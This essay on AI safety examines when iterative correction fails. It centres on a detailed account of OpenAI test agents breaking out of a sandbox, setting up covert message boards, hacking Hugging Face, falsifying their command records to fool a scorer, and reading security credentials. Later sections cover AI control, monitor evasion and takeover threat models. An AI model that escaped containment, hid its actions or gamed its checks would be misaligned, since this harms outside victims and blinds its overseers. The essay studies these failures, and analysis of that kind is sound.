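A researcher who plants errors in papers can count the ones reviewers miss, which nobody can do in ordinary research. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, then asked AI models and two commercial reviewing tools to find them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had to rewrite the errors several times because the first set was too easy to find.

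The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. This weakness matters for safety assessments, where the worst error may be an assumption that nobody wrote down. The trouble with Wentworth's garage fusion generator likewise comes from a question that nobody asked.

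Litvak considers using planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch only 10 percent of the planted errors of one type, there are probably about ten times as many real errors of that type as they find. This fails for any type they never catch, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. He also did not measure false alarms, and does not know how closely his planted errors resemble real ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of alignment papers and another team hunts for them with AI help. They report no results yet.

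They also propose testing agents on questions that researchers have already answered. An agent would receive the notes of a project that finished after the agent's training data ended, continue the work, and have its conclusions compared with what the researchers found. To test how well agents combine related evidence, researchers could ask them to predict sets of events that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues report no results for these tests either. Past questions are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody managed to answer, so an agent could do well on them and still be wrong about questions that nobody has been able to answer.

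### Where the remedies are enough

Developers can work around unrecognised errors when something other than a reviewer's opinion eventually shows whether an answer is right, and a wrong answer does little harm in the meantime. This is true of most programming, much of mathematics, and the repair of failures that several good benchmarks measure. Chen's agents may already be useful there, provided people keep looking for side effects that the benchmarks don't measure.

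Reviewing research is harder, but developers can at least plant errors to learn which kinds of mistake their reviewers miss. If they find that AI reviewers overlook omissions, they can have people check for what is missing.

None of these methods yet works for judging whether a large body of evidence shows that a much more capable system is safe. There are no past cases with known answers to test the judgement on, and experts may not know which errors to plant. Until that changes, a developer can limit what depends on this judgement by first running the new system in a sealed data centre like the one Buhl and colleagues describe, where people may notice that an assessment was over-optimistic while they can still correct it. But this helps only with errors that become apparent inside the data centre, and someone still has to judge the research that leaves it.

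## A failure that did give feedback: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI thought it had sealed off the computers it uses to test its models' hacking skills. In July 2026, AI agents being tested there reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies survived, and investigators have since published well over a hundred pages on what happened.

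Carlsmith and Marks both hope that developers will learn from smaller failures before they face a fatal one. The breach is a good test of that hope, which requires developers to get feedback and act on it before something worse happens.

### The breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a particular flaw and bring back hidden data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of its public products to measure the most the models could do, according to its technical report on the incident. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation.

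Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from this group. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

The agents were not supposed to be able to talk to one another, but they shared a service for installing software, and they left messages there by creating folders with the message as the name. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

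About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They used login credentials exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on 41 of the company's servers, and they copied four private collections of code. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". But METR counted 533 agents as active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined in.

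### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the breach first, when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they got in, and announced the breach on 16 July. It did not know whose agents they were. Commercial AI models refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours.

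OpenAI did not know that it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own alarm went off because the agents had broken into its internal systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers. It said so publicly on 21 July.

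OpenAI had received earlier signals, which its technical report lists.

| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced this to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
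| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

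The late-May sighting was hardly corrective feedback, because it did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. The 27 June alert did reach people who could act, but they let the test continue even though they knew agents were using a message board to move through the network.

On 5 July, staff repaired only the part of the problem they understood. They closed the flaw the agents had used to take control, and the rebuild happened to wipe the message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another route to the internet, and by that evening they had a new board. Unlike the laptops Google repaired, these agents kept looking for a way round the fix.

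OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the first sighting to a full response. Hugging Face found the intruders and shut them out in two days, while OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to connect it with its own agents. Understanding the cause took another five weeks, until OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August.

### Working out why the agents did it

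The first explanation, which Hugging Face inferred from its own records, was that the agents wanted to steal the answers (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR and Redwood found that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task.

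But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag, though OpenAI's version did not. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by putting the answers out of reach, but agents that try to fool a scorer may also falsify the record of their actions, which human investigators depend on. In about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, agents had made it look as if they ran one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out others that were harder to spot.

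Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that they discovered this only on their second-to-last day. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the original schedule, they would probably have missed it.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. During one of the research model's training runs, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their task. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Training therefore did give feedback on this failure, but the feedback made the failure more likely.

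The outside investigation leaves gaps. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The investigators could not run the research model. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

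Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed out a case in the report where the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. Some also argued that the report was not truly independent, since OpenAI could remove non-public information and decide whether to invite the investigators again. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. So there is outside evidence about what the agents did and why, but the evidence that OpenAI fixed the causes came mostly from OpenAI.

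### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model, though on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. It also paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and says the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says the pause lasted two weeks and the large run restarted on 28 August.

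OpenAI based its new security rules on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. Risky tests must now run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI also removed the shared software service from this research environment and began using its own models to search for weaknesses.

The change to monitoring was probably more important. Before the breach, AI monitors read the chain of thought in many of OpenAI's training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under a rule like this on 27 June, the on-call staff would have needed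 a reason to let the test continue.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI trained the monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour better after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar failure.

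The agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data to running commands on its servers. Under the new deadlines, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, with another 30 minutes for a decision. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, but a more capable system might need far less than eleven hours.

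OpenAI is also changing what it rewards, so that models learn to report that a task is broken and stop, and to distrust instructions from agents they have no reason to trust. These changes address the causes most directly, but they are also the hardest to check. In an early experiment, OpenAI found that models in ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products. That is encouraging for the products, but developers will still want to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, and this failure happened during such a test.

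### Did it happen again?

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from another restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI attributed the escape to a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access.

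This was a different vulnerability from the unknown flaws in the software service that agents exploited in July, but in both cases a model in a restricted environment looked for a way out and found one. In August, OpenAI had said that its new controls would prevent a single failure from giving a model unauthorised internet access. Either those controls did not yet cover this environment or they did not work as intended.

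The response was much faster. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, so the pause must have started on about the day of the escape.

OpenAI announced this pause hours after disclosing another set of incidents, and some news reports connected the two. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. One case involved keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently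 from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

These incidents took place during the summer, so they are poor evidence that OpenAI failed to learn from its July investigation. They also seem to have a different cause, since these agents were gathering information online and overstepped their task, whereas the ExploitGym agents had to break out to get online. They do show how late feedback can arrive, since OpenAI was still reviewing them in late September.

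Also in late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is accurate, the correction loop worked, since OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it before release. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the improved environments. The agents succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes, moving between systems, reaching the live internet and communicating across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out that a persistent agent could find a more difficult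 route.

One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They had not released a new version, so the correction did not reach users for months.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood announced that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

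### Incidents at other companies

Other developers had similar failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during Anthropic's tests, some of which dated back to April. Those tests were misconfigured, so the immediate cause was closer to that of OpenAI's September incident than to the chain of unknown flaws behind the Hugging Face breach.

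The timing suggests that the Hugging Face breach prompted other companies to look for, or at least disclose, failures of their own, so that one company's failure gave feedback to the whole industry. Their disclosures also mean that similar failures had happened before, and that this was the first announced by an outside victim. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

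### Two readings

On the hopeful reading, the correction loop worked. People could read the agents' reasoning, the damage was limited, and OpenAI preserved the transcripts and let outsiders study them. It then changed its rules and responded to the next escape within about a day instead of eight weeks. Greenblatt also notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to hide things from an automated scorer.

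OpenAI adds that the breach came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents. Some readers of the outside report blamed ExploitGym, which tells models to hack and then gives them impossible tasks. That setup makes the behaviour easier to provoke than in ordinary use. But the first escape attempt in OpenAI's account, on 8 May, and the message board, which began four days later, both started with agents whose tasks had nothing to do with hacking. The first agent was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open some linked files, and the second needed a missing file about proteins.

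Those early failures support a less hopeful reading. They were the small, harmless kind that OpenAI was supposed to learn from, and it had two months to do so before agents broke into another company. Feedback worked better after July, but only once the harm had reached someone outside OpenAI who noticed it and made it public. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If few of them had noticed it themselves, Hugging Face was unusually alert, and developers cannot rely on the next victim to raise the alarm.

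A more capable system might also have been harder to catch. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool people instead of the scorer. She estimates that within about six months of the breach report, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Those copies could then recruit later models and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. She calls the breach a major warning shot and is not sure that another one this clear will come before it is too late. She offers no measurement to support this personal judgement. However, AISI's simulated attacks showed that the ability to break into networks is growing quickly, and the July agents were visible mainly because they were not trying to hide from people.

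They also had some of the means to do so. On 19 July, a few hours after OpenAI's alarm finally went off, agents read 956 secrets stored in its systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

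## Which causes of missing feedback lead to catastrophe

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had a signal and was still there to act on it. In the other cases, people lost the signal at different points, and four questions distinguish these cases.

| Cause and case | Any signal? | Does someone able to act survive? | Can people get it earlier? | Does the remedy work if the system resists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
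| Rarity: calculator hacking in ChatGPT | Yes, once enough people use the model | Yes, unless the first case is terminal | Partly, from near misses and replayed conversations | Not if the model recognises the tests |
| Delay: leaded petrol | Yes, but proof of the harm to children's intelligence took 56 years | Yes | Yes, from lead in dust and blood | Petrol can't resist, but an AI system could keep an indicator looking normal |
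| Capability threshold: the 32-step simulated attack | No complete attack until a model is able to finish | Yes, in a simulation | Yes, by counting completed steps | Not if the model underperforms on purpose |
| Terminal outcome: the Viking 1 lander | Only silence | NASA's engineers did, but could no longer reach the lander | Perhaps, from a trial on Earth | No later chance to apply one |
| Concealment: the model with a planted objective | Almost none in conversation | Yes, until the system acts on its objective | Yes, with access to its weights and training data | Uncertain, since training may teach it to hide better |
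| Unrecognised error: flawed safety research | Yes, but readers take the work for sound | Yes, unless someone releases a dangerous system because of it | Partly, by planting errors | Untested, and reviewers already miss honest mistakes |

None of these failures took away humanity's ability to learn. Each "unless" or "until" in the survival column marks a case where a terminal outcome combines with another cause of missing feedback.

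### Reasoning backwards from catastrophe

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that if AI kills everyone, the correction loop has probably failed, because people can probably fix the problems they see. Wentworth doesn't make the reverse claim, that a failure without feedback will probably be catastrophic, and it doesn't follow from the argument.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of AI failure and 10 of them are catastrophic. All 10 lack feedback, and so do 200 harmless kinds. Wentworth's claim is true here, because every catastrophic kind lacks feedback. But only 10 of the 210 kinds that lack feedback (under 5 percent) are catastrophic.

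Missing feedback is still a useful clue that a failure may be catastrophic. Only 1 percent of all kinds of failure are catastrophic, compared with almost 5 percent of the kinds that lack feedback. But a researcher who treated all 210 kinds that lack feedback alike would spend 95 percent of the effort on harmless failures. A further clue is whether a failure could destroy the means of correction. If 25 of the 210 kinds could do so, and those 25 include all the catastrophic kinds, then 40 percent of the 25 are catastrophic.

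The invented numbers assume that every catastrophe lacks feedback, which is doubtful. A reader of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* writes, without giving a source, that at least two people had worked out in classified reports how the type of reactor at Chernobyl could explode. The reader says the authorities thought a repair too expensive for such a risk and instead told operators to keep the reactor away from the dangerous conditions. The control room did not display the figure operators needed to follow that instruction. If this is right, people understood the danger and only the repair was missing. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue.

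People who can fix a problem may not do so. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers could botch even an easy version of alignment. One of its readers commented that optimists often ask whether we *could* solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether we *will*. If three of the ten catastrophic kinds of failure were like Chernobyl, researchers who studied only failures without feedback would miss all three.

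### Does iteration either work or fail?

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, one critic called the division into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails a false choice. The critic argued that iteration can work better or worse, and that people survive if it works well enough to pass some threshold. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, but on balance it might help developers enough to pass that threshold.

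Wentworth answered that ordinary iteration happens without alignment researchers. Customers complain, engineers fix bugs, and companies pay people to test their products. Companies will often fix models by collecting bad examples and training them away, because that is one of the few easy methods. If this is enough, people probably survive without any special research on RLHF, and if it falls far short, the research doesn't save them. The research therefore makes a difference only if ordinary iteration falls just short, and Wentworth thinks that happens in almost no futures.

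The critic thinks the band of near misses is wide enough to matter. It includes futures where RLHF works only because researchers studied it well in advance, and futures where RLHF fails but studying its failures early leads to something better. The critic argues that even if only 5 percent of futures were near misses, they might still be the best ones to work on.

The value of a line of research is roughly the share of futures where it could help, multiplied by its chance of succeeding there. If 5 percent of futures are near misses and research on iteration would rescue half of them, it adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of survival. If iteration is hopeless in 90 percent of futures and a search for entirely new methods would rescue 1 percent of those, that search adds 0.9 points, so research on iteration is the better choice. But if only 1 percent of futures are near misses, research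 on iteration adds 0.5 points, and the search for new methods is better.

I invented all of these numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones. Another commenter argued that methods that don't use iteration would probably have a low success rate, because technical progress usually comes from trial and error.

In a further reply, a commenter said that researchers can often recast a hard problem in a form they can test, and Wentworth partly agreed. The commenter's example was *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which researchers stated in a form that lets others propose toy solutions and look for counterexamples. Wentworth said that making hidden things visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and the main reason interpretability is valuable. Anthropic's auditing game also made a hard problem testable, by planting a hidden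 objective for the teams to find.

Whether a failure gives feedback depends partly on how hard people have tried to get it. A researcher who defended work on debate and latent knowledge complained that people often give up on iteration at the first apparent obstacle. A problem that is intractable in general can still have good solutions for the cases that arise in practice.

### Max Harms's estimate

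In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms asks whether a very careful team could start with an imperfect AI system and iterate towards a safe one. He imagines a system called Yunna, roughly equal to a thousand fast-thinking people with IQs of 150. Its developers have trained it to be *corrigible*, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown, but their training data contain mistakes. They can read its reasoning, study its internals, limit the number of copies and set traps for it. Harms also assumes Yunna answers to one wise and cautious person, and leaves out politics and competition.

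He groups Wentworth's reasons for failure into three dangers and guesses how likely each is to end in disaster:

- A sudden jump in ability: 25 percent.
- Deception or hidden problems: 50 percent.
- Confusion about what corrigibility is, or how to measure it: 70 percent.

Harms treats the three dangers as independent, which makes the chance of escaping all of them 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. He describes the figures as thinking out loud. The chance would be higher, up to 30 percent, if the dangers tended to occur together, and lower, possibly zero, if they tended to occur separately.

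A critic replied that training a system to look corrigible puts no direct pressure on how it thinks. Yunna could earn high ratings by falsely claiming to have searched its own mind for schemes. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see whether a student understands, but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. Every success is some evidence that the student understands.

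The critic thought that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually measure something other than what they intended. Some fields avoid this problem because enough customers can recognise a bad product.

Harms is right that a student's success is evidence of understanding, provided a student who didn't understand would be less likely to succeed. The teacher's best test is to leave the room, but AI developers are finding the equivalent test harder to run because newer models are better at recognising tests. Harms proposes isolating a few copies of a system and making them believe that nobody is watching, which would work only while developers can still fool the system.

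### When rarity, delay and thresholds become fatal

Wentworth named a sudden jump in capability as one reason iteration might fail. A commenter suggested that the real problem was irreversible catastrophe, and Wentworth agreed. Iteration may eventually find a solution, if there is one, but people may not get enough attempts.

Suppose that a terminal failure becomes possible after a time T, and that one round of noticing, understanding and fixing takes a time L. People then get about

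T / L rounds.

If T is two years and a round takes a month, people get 24 rounds. If the harm takes eight months to appear, they get three. Rare failures make rounds longer because people have to wait for them to appear. If a failure appears only above a capability threshold, a round on it can't begin below that threshold unless people build an early measure, such as AISI's step count. The problem also changes as AI systems improve, so a repair to one model may not fully work on the next.

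If no terminal failure lies ahead, people can still learn from slow feedback, though the delay causes harm. Leaded petrol, for example, took half a century to correct. Rarity, delay and thresholds are therefore dangerous mainly in combination with a terminal outcome.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay used an asteroid to distinguish a deadline from a critical try. If there is time to see one mission fail and send another, the asteroid sets a deadline, and working faster helps. If the only defence is a shield close to Earth, nobody can see how well it works until the asteroid arrives. People then have one critical try, and they depend on lessons from earlier tests carrying over to the real asteroid.

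The best counterexample is a slow harm that never reaches a point where people can no longer correct it. Christiano's gradual loss of control looks like one, but it ends with people unable to correct anything. Climate change is a harder case because people could keep correcting their course and still suffer enormous harm. A reply in the asteroid discussion calls it unlikely to kill everyone but difficult to reverse, with "no save points" to return to.

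A rare failure can also be catastrophic without being terminal. If a model once gave someone working instructions for a pandemic virus, millions might die while many others remained able to investigate. Extinction and permanent loss of control are terminal, but other catastrophes don't have to be.

Another reader of Wentworth's essay gave a reason to expect that most slow failures will stop short of catastrophe. A company that hides its problems goes out of business, or a government that does so loses an election, before the damage threatens everyone else. The people who worked there move on to healthier organisations. Society can still learn from the failure even though the failed organisation can't, as NASA could after it lost the Viking 1 lander.

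This protection is weaker when customers can't see the harm. Drivers couldn't tell that leaded petrol was harming children, so they had no reason to buy from someone else. The protection would also be weaker if one AI system became far more capable than its rivals, or if every company made the same mistake at once.

### What concealment does to the other remedies

Concealment makes the other causes of missing feedback worse because it stops their remedies from working. Forecasts based on near misses and counts of completed steps are both misleading if a model behaves differently in tests. An AI reviewer that wanted to mislead its developers could report the errors they had planted and leave out the real ones.

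Concealment can also turn a recoverable failure into a catastrophe. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thinks the dispute about critical tries depends on how often an alignment failure produces a system that schemes for power. Such a system has a reason to wait until nobody can stop it. A system that only cheats for a higher score isn't a threat to humanity's existence. The line between the two is not sharp, though, since agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, to fool a scoring program.

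Some remedies work however well a system conceals its aims. Developers can confine it to a data centre, limit the number of copies and reset it often. Researchers call this approach *AI control*. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes the aim of control as using even an arbitrarily misaligned model without giving it a chance to do severe harm. Control can fail, as it did at OpenAI in July. The failures there were ordinary software flaws and misjudgements, which people can look for without knowing the system's aims.

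Concealment is catastrophic only when the system is also capable enough to do lasting damage. OpenAI's o3, for example, acted covertly in some tests without endangering anyone.

### When a single try is dangerous

A critical try is not necessarily likely to fail. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins. Germany had one try at attacking through the Ardennes, just as France had one try at defending, and the attack worked. An AI system's first attempt to seize power would also be its only one, though later systems might still try if it were stopped.

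*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* distinguishes the first critical try from the first attempt to find a method. Engineers don't have to build the same bridge a hundred times to get it right. Even people who predict an AI takeover tend to want research to stop only until certain conditions hold, such as a detailed understanding of neural networks. Researchers could presumably meet these conditions without building the dangerous system.

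The comparison with bridges holds only if what researchers learn from the AI systems they can study also applies to the one they can't. Engineers trust a new bridge because steel and concrete behave as they did in earlier ones. Researchers might understand every existing neural network in detail and still not know whether a much more capable one works the same way.

NASA's two lost spacecraft show that terminal failures can differ in how well tests transfer to real conditions. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay noted that the error in Viking's update must have come from Earth, and one asked why a trial on a copy of the lander had not caught it. No test that NASA ran could have caught the probable leak in Mars Observer's valves. A careful developer can prevent a failure like Viking's, but preventing one like Mars Observer's requires a way to recreate the dangerous conditions safely.

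*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes a similar distinction. If alignment is easy, people are probably safe if the methods generalise, but there is "a big risk that we die" if they do not. According to the essay, alignment is more likely to be hard.

A critical try is generally dangerous only when failure is likely and lessons transfer badly, but there are two exceptions. First, small risks add up over many tries. Second, people may neglect lessons that transfer well. At Chernobyl, if the reader's account is correct, the calculations transferred perfectly to the real reactor, but the authorities did not fully act on them.

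### Do the safeguards fail together?

Developers who use *defence in depth* hope that several imperfect safeguards will together do what no single one can. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the AI researcher Florian Mai examine whether this is realistic. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and 10 percent of the time if they always coincide.

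Harms's team has to escape all three dangers, so its chances are better if the dangers tend to occur in the same futures. Correlation has the opposite effect on a developer with ten safeguards, who needs only one to hold and is worse off if they tend to fail together.

Dung and Mai then judge how seven alignment techniques would hold up under seven conditions. Two of the techniques are RLHF and debate. The other five are:

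- *AI feedback*: an AI system rates a model's answers by written principles, in place of human raters.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
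- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats.

Four of Dung and Mai's conditions correspond closely to causes of missing feedback: a threshold, concealment, unrecognised error and poor transfer. In the table, "weak" means that they see a non-negligible chance that the technique fails under that condition.

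| Technique | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Deception early in training | Work as hard to judge as to do | Alignment training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| AI feedback | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Debate | Weak | Holds | Weak | Weak |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Weak | Holds | Weak |
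| Scientist AI | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Weak |

These judgements are based on argument, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. The judgements are not always consistent. For example, Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as safe from early deception in their table, but they write in the text that it may be prone to it.

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share all four weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection against these conditions. Neither rarity nor delay is among the seven conditions, which weakly supports the view that these two causes are easier to engineer around. The support is weak because Dung and Mai chose the conditions themselves and left safety evaluations out of their study.

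Dung and Mai are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because each still works where the other is weak. But both are weak if alignment training generalises badly. The combination also depends on debate exposing a deceptive system. Dung and Mai infer that it would from mathematical results about idealised debates, but in practice many human judges still chose the false statement after a debate. Using both techniques also costs more than using one, so if debate is too expensive for companies to use, adding a cheap second technique doesn't solve that problem.

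Whether safeguards fail together also depends on how capable the AI system is. Anthropic's essay argues that a system of roughly human ability would struggle to evade half a dozen good safeguards at once. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its readable internal activity, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones, while people spot-checked its work. But a much more capable system might find ways around the safeguards that no human tester had imagined. Safeguards that fail separately against today's models could therefore fail together against a later one, and tests on today's models would not show this.

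### Choosing what to work on

Companies already have reasons to fix a failure that customers notice and that leaves everyone able to respond. Wentworth's point about ordinary iteration is strongest for these failures, and extra safety research on them probably adds least. This reasoning doesn't cover failures that could be impossible to recover from the first time they happen, or harms that customers overlook or even enjoy, such as flattery.

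For the remaining failures, Dung and Mai advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different circumstances from the existing ones, even if the new techniques are less reliable. Suppose a developer's current safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Technique A fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the current safeguard also fails. Technique B fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the current safeguard. Both safeguards would fail together 5 percent of the time if the developer added A, but only 3 percent of the time if the developer added B, even though B is less reliable than A.

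They also consider generalisation from alignment training one of the most pressing areas, because six of their seven techniques depend on it. This is the question of transfer again, and progress on it would make results from weaker systems more useful for judging stronger ones. Researchers can make some progress now by checking whether a fix made to one model persists in its successors, but the same check would come too late on a system that could take over.

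Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist shutdown, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

Work that keeps mistakes reversible helps regardless of why feedback is missing. In a reply beneath his essay, Wentworth writes that a mistake in one round must be fixable in a later one, and that acting once on malicious advice from an AI could break the loop permanently. This favours research on containment, staged release and restoring earlier versions. It also supports Carlsmith's aim, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, of ensuring that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over.

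Some of the most promising techniques may be too expensive for companies that fear falling behind. Dung and Mai rate Scientist AI and iterated amplification as having the fewest weaknesses but the highest cost, and propose that publicly funded projects develop them. They also consider political action central to making developers willing and able to pay for safety. Technical research on feedback can't replace political action, because a developer who understands a danger may still decide that the repair costs too much, as the Soviet authorities reportedly did.
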